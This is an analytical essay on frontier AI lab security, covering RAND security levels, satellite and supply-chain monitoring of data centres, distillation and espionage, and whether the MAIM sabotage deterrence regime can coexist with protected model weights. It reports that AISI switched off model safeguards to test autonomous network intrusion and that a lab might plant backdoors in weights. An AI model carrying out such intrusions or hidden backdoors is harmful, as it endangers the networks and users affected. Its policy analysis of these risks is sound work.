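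The chips have weaknesses as well. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and commercial security designs aren't meant to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware. New security features take years to develop, so labs would have to press manufacturers for them well before they needed SL5.

The draft takes its building rules from the standard that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle secret information. The rules that apply depend on whether the lab wants to guard only against theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage and theft of algorithms.

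The US government has begun work on its own guidance. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, identifies threats and security gaps and offers basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as a response to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for a workshop organised by NIST (2026) the same month includes talks on the task force's SL5 proposal and on an SL3 standard from RAND.

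### What the labs have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections. Under its 2025 policy, the security part of those protections had to give model weights strong protection against non-state attackers, which is roughly the aim of SL3.

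Anthropic recommends stronger security for AI that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. At that point, every frontier developer should be able to argue convincingly that even teams backed by top-tier states couldn't cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it won't promise to follow the recommendation unless its competitors do. Its own plans for that stage include ambitious security research and detailed logs of all critical development work.

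SL4 seems too low for that aim. RAND defines it as stopping the standard operations of leading states, but a lab that had automated its research would surely attract their top-priority ones. Anthropic does leave room to adjust the level to the strongest plausible attackers. It also would not require developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime to treat one another as threats to their weights.

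Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that other labs had promised less in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo blames the market, because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not committing unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations.

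Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich consulted 21 security experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They conclude that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. They worry most about attacks on hardware, where responsibility is divided among many suppliers and secret chip designs make independent testing difficult. For example, an attacker might tamper with a cable or cooling system before it is installed. They also note that most AI companies don't have to report security incidents. OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the intruder had no link to a foreign government.

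Outsiders' ratings of the labs' security are therefore partly guesswork, but none of this evidence suggests that a leading lab can currently keep out a rival state that makes breaking in a top priority.

### What security costs

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than the $1 billion that RAND allows for even the largest attack. His estimate includes the cost of an ordinary data centre of the same size, so the extra cost of security could be much lower. He wants the US government to own the facilities, and to build small pilot sites for inference first.

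Researchers would also lose time. RAND expects SL4 to require much bigger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels. At SL5, staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that a lab must limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or unworkable. Much depends on how well labs can design software that lets researchers work with a model without letting them copy it.

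A lab would also have to investigate its own employees. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting. For the top tiers, investigators would interview employees and their referees, and the lab would closely watch the employees' work and restrict what they could do after leaving. Only people in the highest tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they would have to go in pairs. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents without the government's help.

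A lab that accepts that help could lose some of its foreign researchers. The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, so a lab that adopted the government's rules would have to move many non-citizens to less sensitive work or lose them. A lab with its own vetting system could be more flexible, but it would have less information about the people it was checking.

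Labs in a close race have good reason to put off these security measures. The SL5 Task Force tries to reduce the problem by preparing the slow parts, such as buildings and hardware, in advance, so that a lab can delay the daily restrictions until it needs them.

### Protection against physical attack

These measures would do little against a missile. The guards, double doors and shielded rooms in the SL5 draft are meant to stop intruders and eavesdroppers. Nevo would involve the Defense Department in physical security, but he doesn't propose burying the facilities or giving them air defences, so his figure of tens of billions probably doesn't include either.

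Burying a large data centre is difficult because almost all the power supplied to its computers ends up as heat. Builders could put the chips at a site like New Carlisle underground, but the cooling system would still have to release about a gigawatt of heat at the surface, and the site would still need a power supply. An attacker could stop the work by hitting the cooling plant or the power supply without reaching the chips.

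Spreading a project across several sites makes it less dependent on any one building but makes its information harder to secure. A developer with ten sites has ten buildings to guard and probably more copies of the weights to track. Nevo and colleagues list extra, less secure copies among the routes to theft, and advise labs to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. The SL5 draft's limit on data leaving each enclave might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange updates once a day on physical drives, which would be very different from current practice.

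Air defence doesn't conflict with information security in this way, but a private lab can't provide it. The lab's government would have to decide that the data centre should get interceptors ahead of a city or an air base.

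## How much can a rival learn about an AI project from outside?

A lab that adopted every measure in the SL5 draft would still need a building, electricity and chips, and it would probably still sell some of its models. Foreign analysts can study all of these from outside the lab and learn a good deal about the size of a project, but much less about what its researchers are doing.

### Buildings, power and cooling

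A government can photograph a data centre from orbit without permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on building permits and company statements, which aren't reliable enough on their own.

Analysts recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out how this clue weakens as facilities get smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

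| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can analysts recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly, if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | No |

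A facility with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a building that small is conspicuous. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better than this open research.

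New Carlisle is about a hundred times over the threshold. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Infrared images can help show that a site is in use, because chips that run constantly keep its temperature steady all day. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI admits that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it.

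Electricity records also give a rough measure of a data centre's activity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explains that an analyst can estimate how many arithmetic operations a data centre's chips have performed from the energy it has used. A foreign agency would have to get the records from the utility or steal them. The records also produce many false leads, because cryptocurrency mines and cold-storage warehouses draw power just as steadily.

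Vetting staff and encrypting weights would not hide a lab's heat or electricity use. The owner would have to disguise the site or generate its own power.

### Chip purchases

Sales records cover more of the world's computing power than photographs do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It has located the facilities for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities. A rival may therefore know that a company has bought a million chips without knowing where they all are or what they are running.

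Smuggling makes the records less reliable for China, which the United States has barred from buying the most advanced American chips since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is an inference about chips that investigators probably missed.

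Smuggled chips leave some traces. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers to reconstruct three likely routes into China, one of which involves purchases by universities. A lab can't hide such records by improving its own security, because they belong to suppliers, shippers and customs offices, but it can make its purchases harder to trace by using intermediaries.

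### How large a project could a state hide?

Detection is much less certain when the owner is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the upper end of that range to be difficult to conceal. They don't estimate the probability of finding one. They suggest using the number of chips with no known owner, on the order of a million, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

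A site in that range could train a serious model. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that rate, 10,000 of them would take nine to ten months to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2025. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take a month. The project would still have far less computing power than the biggest open ones, so it would probably need better methods to overtake them.

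*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares hiding places for a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre on the seabed would be hard to find once built, but technicians would struggle to reach the chips, which need a lot of hands-on maintenance during a large training run. A converted mine would be easier to maintain. An ordinary industrial building would be the easiest option, because deliveries and staff coming and going would attract no attention.

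The most optimistic figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate assumes that both governments have agreed to the search and have manufacturers' customer records, auditors in the chip factories and joint control over new chips. An intelligence agency working alone would have no right to any of this, so it would probably find fewer chips.

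### Staff, publications and released models

Job advertisements, research papers and staff moves can show what a lab is interested in and how fast it is growing. Procurement documents can show similar things about armed forces. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analyses thousands of AI-related documents that the Chinese military published over three years. They show the military acquiring advanced American chips, as well as AI models trained on such chips or copied from American models.

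Small secret projects leave fewer of these traces because they employ fewer people. A lab can also stop publishing its research and restrict what its staff say in public, so strong security would keep much of this information from rivals.

Released models are better evidence of what a developer can do, since anyone can test them. If the developer publishes the weights, foreign analysts can also run and modify the model on their own machines. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, raised a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate in one news cycle.

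But a release shows what a lab had already finished, and the lab may never release its best system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines how companies could use their most advanced models internally, including to automate AI research. A lab can also release or withhold models regardless of how good its security is.

### What a public interface gives away

Many labs sell access to their models over the internet but keep the weights private. A rival can open an account, ask millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, reproduces some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights.

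In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes how the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the models, probably with their government's knowledge. The companies' developers shared premium subscriptions, used resellers that hid who was asking, and got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. Some campaigns targeted the models' written reasoning as well as their final answers.

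The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, but at least one detail of their case conflicts with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 first appeared in January 2025, and neither American model was on sale until August or later. The list therefore can't accurately describe how DeepSeek made the original R1, though the company later updated both R1 and V3.

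If the general accusation is right, capability can leak from a lab even if its weights stay secure. The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Keeping the weights on an isolated network would not help, because customers still have to receive the model's answers, and the lab could stop the leak completely only by withholding the model.

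Distillation may make a rival less afraid of falling behind, since it narrows the gap. But it gives the rival information only about models that customers can already use.

### Spying inside the lab

To learn about unreleased models, unpublished methods or the managers' plans, a rival needs a source inside the lab or access to its computers. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

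Spies can also approach a lab's suppliers. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) discusses allegations that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative targeted Jensen Huang while he was chief executive of Nvidia. It cautions that the episode isn't evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical surveillance cheap and produce a great deal of disinformation and noise. Intelligence agencies would then depend more on human sources. The SL5 draft's vetting and escorts are meant to keep those sources out of the lab, and its isolated network would block most remote intrusions. Good security would limit spying inside the lab more than any other way a rival can learn about the project.

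### Who is doing the research?

A lab could begin an intelligence recursion, the main candidate for a red line under MAIM, without changing anything visible from outside. It could use the same chips in the same building and draw the same amount of power, while AI systems took over from researchers in choosing the experiments and writing the code.

Analysts could look for indirect signs, such as a lab hiring fewer researchers, keeping more of its computing power for itself or improving its products unusually fast. But a lab might also hire fewer people to save money, or reserve chips for an ordinary training run. Someone reading the staff's messages or experiment records would have much better evidence.

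Labs volunteer some information. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%.

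A foreign government can learn more about automation from these numbers than from any photograph of a data centre, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to measure the share of work that Claude led, while OpenAI measured success on assigned tasks, so the two figures can't be compared. Neither shows how close a lab is to doing without human researchers, and a rival can't check them from outside. A lab that expected sabotage if it reported a recursion would have a strong reason to stop publishing such figures.

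### Arnold's four observability problems

In his August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that poor observation could cause both false alarms and missed warnings. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was surging ahead, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing programme. Or American agencies might not notice a powerful new model design until China had superintelligence.

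Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex near Beijing may hide a data centre for developing AGI. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would conceal any evidence if it had such a programme. On that reasoning, searching from outside could never rule out a hidden data centre, which shows how a false alarm might begin.

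The first problem Arnold raises is that chips, computing power and data centres are poor proxies for progress. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much, and they are harder to observe. His example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it for much less than leading American models cost, and credited its success partly to better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

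There had been public warning signs. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer, the trading firm behind DeepSeek, had acquired more than 10,000 of what were then Nvidia's most advanced chips by mid-2022. Analysts could have known that DeepSeek had the hardware for serious research, but not how well its researchers would use it. Outsiders may then have overestimated the breakthrough. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Outsiders learned what the model could do only because DeepSeek published it.

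The second problem is that a lab might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival could work out what had happened. A government that suspected this was about to happen could wait for better evidence or attack on the evidence it had, and that choice would depend heavily on how often such alarms are false. Each side would know that the other faced the same dilemma, which could tempt both to strike early. Arnold mentions a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years, but even that would be long enough to respond only if intelligence agencies noticed the recursion early and their leaders believed them.

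The third problem is that AI development is dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models and several more in Europe, and some of these labs operate at many sites. He thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to the state and China can freely surveil its own people.

Developers could also disperse a single training run, but this would be expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's large model of 2024, would cost about $441 million under the limits of one proposed treaty. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost several billion dollars. Spending on that scale leaves traces, and the paper concludes that intelligence work, financial audits and inspections could together expose such a project, though none would be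 enough alone against a determined state. Audits and inspections require an agreement, so a rival that could only spy would find the project harder to detect.

Finally, spying can itself cause escalation. An agent who copies a lab's research notes to judge its progress has also stolen its methods, and the lab can't know which the agent was after. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues from nuclear history that spies tend to increase enmity between competitors, and that this raises the risk of accidents. It also warns that secrecy, the obvious defence, may add to the danger by making AI systems more opaque. Arnold expects states to spread false information about their own progress, so even successful spies could misjudge how far a rival has got.

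### Does any AI race have these problems?

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they reply to him, as they do to Rehman and colleagues, that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM.

They are right about the source of the fear, but some strategies depend on good observation more than others. If a government followed Mazarr's advice to make itself resilient and overestimated a rival's progress, it could waste money on defences, but no worse. Under MAIM, the same mistake could lead it to sabotage a harmless project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that a regime based on threats of sabotage stays stable only if states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. They think both conditions probably hold for now, because frontier training needs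 many thousands of advanced chips, but they say this could change.

That judgement is sound for the size and location of large projects, which are hard to hide. It is weaker for automated research, where a rival depends on spies or on what the lab chooses to publish. Hendrycks and Khoja propose measures that could provide the missing information, but the most informative, data centre inspections, need the consent of the state being watched.

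## Can a state protect model weights and stay open to sabotage?

Until governments agree to inspections, MAIM depends on foreign spies and saboteurs being able to reach AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues still want AI companies to improve their security. They try to reconcile this with MAIM by asking companies to protect model weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them for ideological reasons, but not from the most capable states. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres.

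### Protection from terrorists but not from superpowers

Most of their advice to companies is ordinary good practice. They recommend that staff use multifactor login, lock unattended screens and close the blinds during internal presentations, and that only people who need the weights have access to them. They also recommend that governments help vet job applicants and tell companies how foreign hackers operate. These measures roughly match SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop crime syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees.

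A company could also try to deter thieves from using its weights by announcing, truthfully or as a bluff, that it has planted backdoors in them. The announcement would probably worry a foreign army more than a terrorist group, which has less to lose if a stolen model misbehaves. It would therefore work best against the thieves Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about least.

Their main fear is that someone will publish the weights. Some people in the industry believe that everyone should have access to the technology, and others believe that AIs should be free. If an employee with such views publishes the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons, nobody can take them back. A rival government that steals the same model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists, although the stolen copy is only as secure as that government's computers.

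Hendrycks and colleagues argue against going further. Closing every route to a superpower's spies could take years of extreme effort and slow down American AI. They wrote in 2025 that Chinese nationals made up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these researchers would drive them abroad, and the rest would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the effort to fail and to raise the risk that MAIM escalates.

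Better technology, or the advance preparation that the SL5 Task Force proposes, could weaken the objections about cost and talent. But cheaper security would not reduce the risk of escalation, so Hendrycks and his co-authors would still have a reason to advise against keeping Chinese intelligence out, even if a lab could do it at no cost.

### When theft narrows the gap

Their example of an escalation ladder puts stealing weights with covert sabotage, one step above espionage. This fits Khoja's point, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, that theft narrows the leader's advantage.

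Suppose an American lab has trained a model that can do AI research by itself, and Chinese agents copy it. If China has enough chips to run the model at scale, it now has much less reason to fear American dominance. Because the theft damages nothing and the American lab may not know about it, a frightened government would find it a far safer response than a missile strike.

China's relief from stealing the model might not last, because the American lab would keep improving it and China would have to steal the next version too. Theft also increases the danger that someone loses control of the AI, since two countries would be running the dangerous model instead of one.

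An attacker could also combine theft with sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports such a plan, as described by national security professionals. China would wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, covertly disrupt the lab's work and let Chinese companies finish developing the technology. China would then take the lead from the United States, which would have the motive for a maiming attack.

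### The case for a full lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo while he worked there. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay published after he left, he argued that superintelligence might well arrive before the end of the decade. According to Harris and Harris, he predicted that national security officials would eventually recognise this, and that proposals to lock down the labs or even nationalise them would then reach the president.

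Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year working out what such a lockdown would involve. They interviewed over 100 specialists, including special forces veterans, former intelligence officers and lab employees, and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher told them of a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab. American agencies can't freely spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government does.

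Under MAIM, this kind of access keeps a rival calm. Harris and Harris conclude from the same access that the United States has no real lead until it secures its labs. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and they redacted the details of the most alarming attacks, so outsiders can't check how bad the situation was.

Harris and Harris describe attacks that would cost little to carry out. A special forces veteran who toured a large data centre estimated that he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris value the facility at $2 billion and say that protecting it from this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

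They also argue that a country in a race can't protect its model weights without protecting the data centre from sabotage. If the United States trained its best model in a data centre that no spy could enter, and China wrecked it, the Americans could either stop and fall behind or move the work to an ordinary site, where Chinese spies could copy the weights.

In a footnote, Harris and Harris make an exception and credit it to Hendrycks. If two states only want to stop each other from reaching superintelligence, neither needs to resume work quickly. An attack on the data centre may stop the owner from using or improving its best model for a while, but the model survives because a copy of the weights is fairly easy to protect.

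Whether Hendrycks's combination of safe weights and exposed data centres can last depends on this exception. A state can leave its data centres exposed if the threat of sabotage has already ended the race. While the race continues, however, an attack on a data centre may lead the state to move its weights to a less secure one, so the combination is least reliable when MAIM is still supposed to be getting states to stop.

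Harris and Harris don't think perfect security is possible either. They want any national superintelligence project to include offensive operations that disrupt Chinese projects from the beginning. They also want security good enough to reveal who is behind an attack, so that the United States can credibly threaten retaliation. Chinese projects would then be open to sabotage while American ones were protected, and it is hard to see why China would accept that. Harris and Harris admit the risk of escalation, but think building superintelligence would probably provoke retaliation anyway.

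More recent advocates of strong security also treat foreign access purely as a threat. *AI Security Priorities* ranks projects for the field, which more than 20 specialists helped to choose and rank. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems tops its list of the most important projects, but isn't on its list of the ten most cost-effective. The paper also favours tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, chips that protect weights and code while in use, and government help with background checks. Nothing on either list would deliberately leave an AI project open to a rival. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs, so they have a commercial interest in some of the recommendations.

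### Measures that stop theft but not sabotage

The strategy that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose needs security measures that hinder some attackers and some kinds of attack much more than others. The table gives rough judgements of how much harder each measure makes five things that MAIM's supporters and critics care about. These judgements are based on how the measures work.

| Measure | Theft by criminals | Theft by states | Reading progress | Corrupting a training run | Destroying hardware |
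|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login and fast software updates | Much harder | Slightly harder | Slightly harder | Slightly harder | No effect |
| Physical limit on outgoing data | Much harder | Harder | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Tamper-resistant hardware for finished weights | Much harder | Harder | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder | Slightly harder |
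| All research on an isolated network | Much harder | Much harder | Much harder | Harder | No effect |
| Screening of training data and code | Slightly harder | Slightly harder | No effect | Harder | No effect |
| Spare copies of the weights at another site | Slightly easier | Slightly easier | No effect | Easier to undo | No effect, but the model survives |
| Burial or air defence | No effect | No effect | Slightly harder | No effect | Harder |

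A physical limit on how much data can leave a lab comes closest to what MAIM needs, because model weights are much larger than anything else a spy or saboteur has to move. A limit that delays the theft of a model by weeks would barely slow a report on the lab's latest experiments, and a saboteur may only have to send in a few lines of altered code.

A lab could combine this limit with tamper-resistant storage, while leaving its staff's messages on ordinary software and building its data centre above ground. Its weights would then be fairly safe, but a rival could still follow the research, corrupt a training run or bomb the site.

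This arrangement doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, which can leave by the same narrow route as a progress report. A rival with enough chips could use those secrets to train a similar model of its own. The lab would also be letting hostile intruders work close to its most valuable files for months, and would have to trust that they never found a way around the limit.

If the lab moved all its research onto an isolated network, the weights would be even safer. A rival could still launch a missile strike, but it would lose most of its view of the project and many of its options for covert tampering.

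Burying a data centre protects the hardware but leaves the computers open to spies and hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long as building on the surface and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They want states to agree not to do it. But they also say missile strikes are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks can sabotage a project with less diplomatic damage. An agreement against bunkers would therefore preserve the option of missile strikes, the attack they least want anyone to use. Whether the cyberattacks they prefer would work depends on computer security, which their proposed agreement doesn't clearly cover.

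### AI hacking and the gap between criminals and states

Barnett and Scher write that a regime based on sabotage requires security strong enough to keep out non-state thieves but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. That level of security is possible only while states are much better than criminals at breaking in, and AI is making expert hacking cheaper.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had for the first time completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models could break into a much better defended network without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the second network with a security firm. The network followed many recommended practices and, unlike those in earlier tests,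 contained no deliberate way in.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The second weakest of RAND's five classes of attacker, professional hackers looking for easy targets, has a budget of up to $10,000 per operation, enough for 59 attempts at the median price.

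AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, so criminals can't get this ability just by buying access. They would have to defeat the safeguards, steal the weights or wait for an equally capable model that anyone can download. The test also used an ordinary kind of company network. Stealing terabytes from an isolated system that limits outgoing data would be much harder.

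The attacks criminals actually carry out are less sophisticated. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that attackers take software designed for testing a company's defences and run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also found that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But the software works faster than people, searches exhaustively and costs little to run. It is also noisy, which makes it easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

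The agency believes that good security practice would prevent nearly every attack it has seen. If that is right, a lab can for now still reach a middle tier of security, where doing the basics well keeps out most criminals but a foreign intelligence service has other ways in.

SL3 may not keep criminals out for long. The NCSC was describing attackers who succeed mainly against organisations that neglect the basics, but AISI's network followed many of the recommended practices and the two newest models still broke in on every completed attempt. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's result, is more urgent and warns that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for all organisations. Once criminals can use such models freely, a lab that wants to stop terrorists may have to adopt measures designed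 for states.

AI is also removing some of the software flaws that spies rely on. In early November, the NCSC's head said that developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month in the core of Linux, an operating system that runs on most servers (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each fix shuts out intelligence agencies as well as criminals. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that working sabotage methods could run out as each side uses up its existing ones and strengthens its defences.

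AI will probably help attackers before it helps defenders. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A lab might therefore go through a period when both criminals and states can get in, then one when neither can get in over a network. There may be no stable period in between when only states can get in.

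States do have some advantages that hacking software can't provide. An intelligence service can place an agent in a lab and wait for years, or put pressure on an employee's relatives. RAND's experts thought a top-priority state operation was far more likely than a crime syndicate to get an agent hired. A state can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the lab. Harris and Harris note that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. They expect Chinese intelligence to target the company.

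A future middle tier could therefore combine very strong network security with a workforce and supply chain that foreign agencies can still penetrate. But that would conflict with Hendrycks's own advice to vet and monitor staff to catch ideological leakers, because the same checks will also catch some foreign agents. A lab can't make an exception for agents who only want to follow the research, because it can't tell them apart from agents who want to steal the weights.

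### Could a treaty forbid good security?

Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent for agreeing to stay vulnerable. The treaty capped the number of defence sites and interceptors, banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers, and restricted where each country could put its large radars. Each superpower knew its missiles would still get through, so it had less need to build thousands more to overwhelm the other's defences.

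Missile defences are big and slow to build, so violations of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were hard to hide from satellites. In 1983, the United States spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and agreed to take the radar down.

A ban on fortified data centres could work in much the same way. Burying a gigawatt data centre would take years and require moving a great deal of earth, and interceptors around a data centre would be hard to disguise. Barnett and Scher suggest an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

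A ban on good computer security would be nearly impossible to verify. Satellite images cannot show whether a lab has encrypted its weights or moved its researchers to an isolated network. A rival could confirm that a lab was easy to break into only by breaking in, and even then it might have entered a decoy. The lab could also fix the vulnerability with a software update the next day.

Only a few states had missiles that could reach an undefended American or Soviet city, but anyone who finds a flaw in a lab's software can exploit it, and the NCSC says that AI can now find a forgotten access key in minutes. Barnett and Scher ask how a project could expose itself to sabotage by "the right actors" alone, and what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. A government could give one rival a private way in, but that would be much closer to an agreed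 inspection than to espionage. The government would also have to order private companies to leave their own property poorly protected, which the missile treaty never required.

The United States justified leaving the treaty with a distinction much like the one between rogue actors and superpowers. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had only a few missiles. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security. Both governments knew that a few dozen interceptors couldn't stop Russia's thousands of warheads. Even so, in 2018 Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

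A rival has nothing comparable to count in computer security. If an American lab said it had hardened its systems only against terrorists, Chinese intelligence would have to judge the claim by how often its own attempts to break in failed.

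## Do hardened labs make a preventive attack more or less likely?

If Chinese spies can no longer break into an American lab, Beijing knows less about the project, which can make an attack more tempting. But Beijing is also less able to sabotage the project, so an attack is less likely to work. A small model shows how these two effects combine.

### A model of the decision to attack

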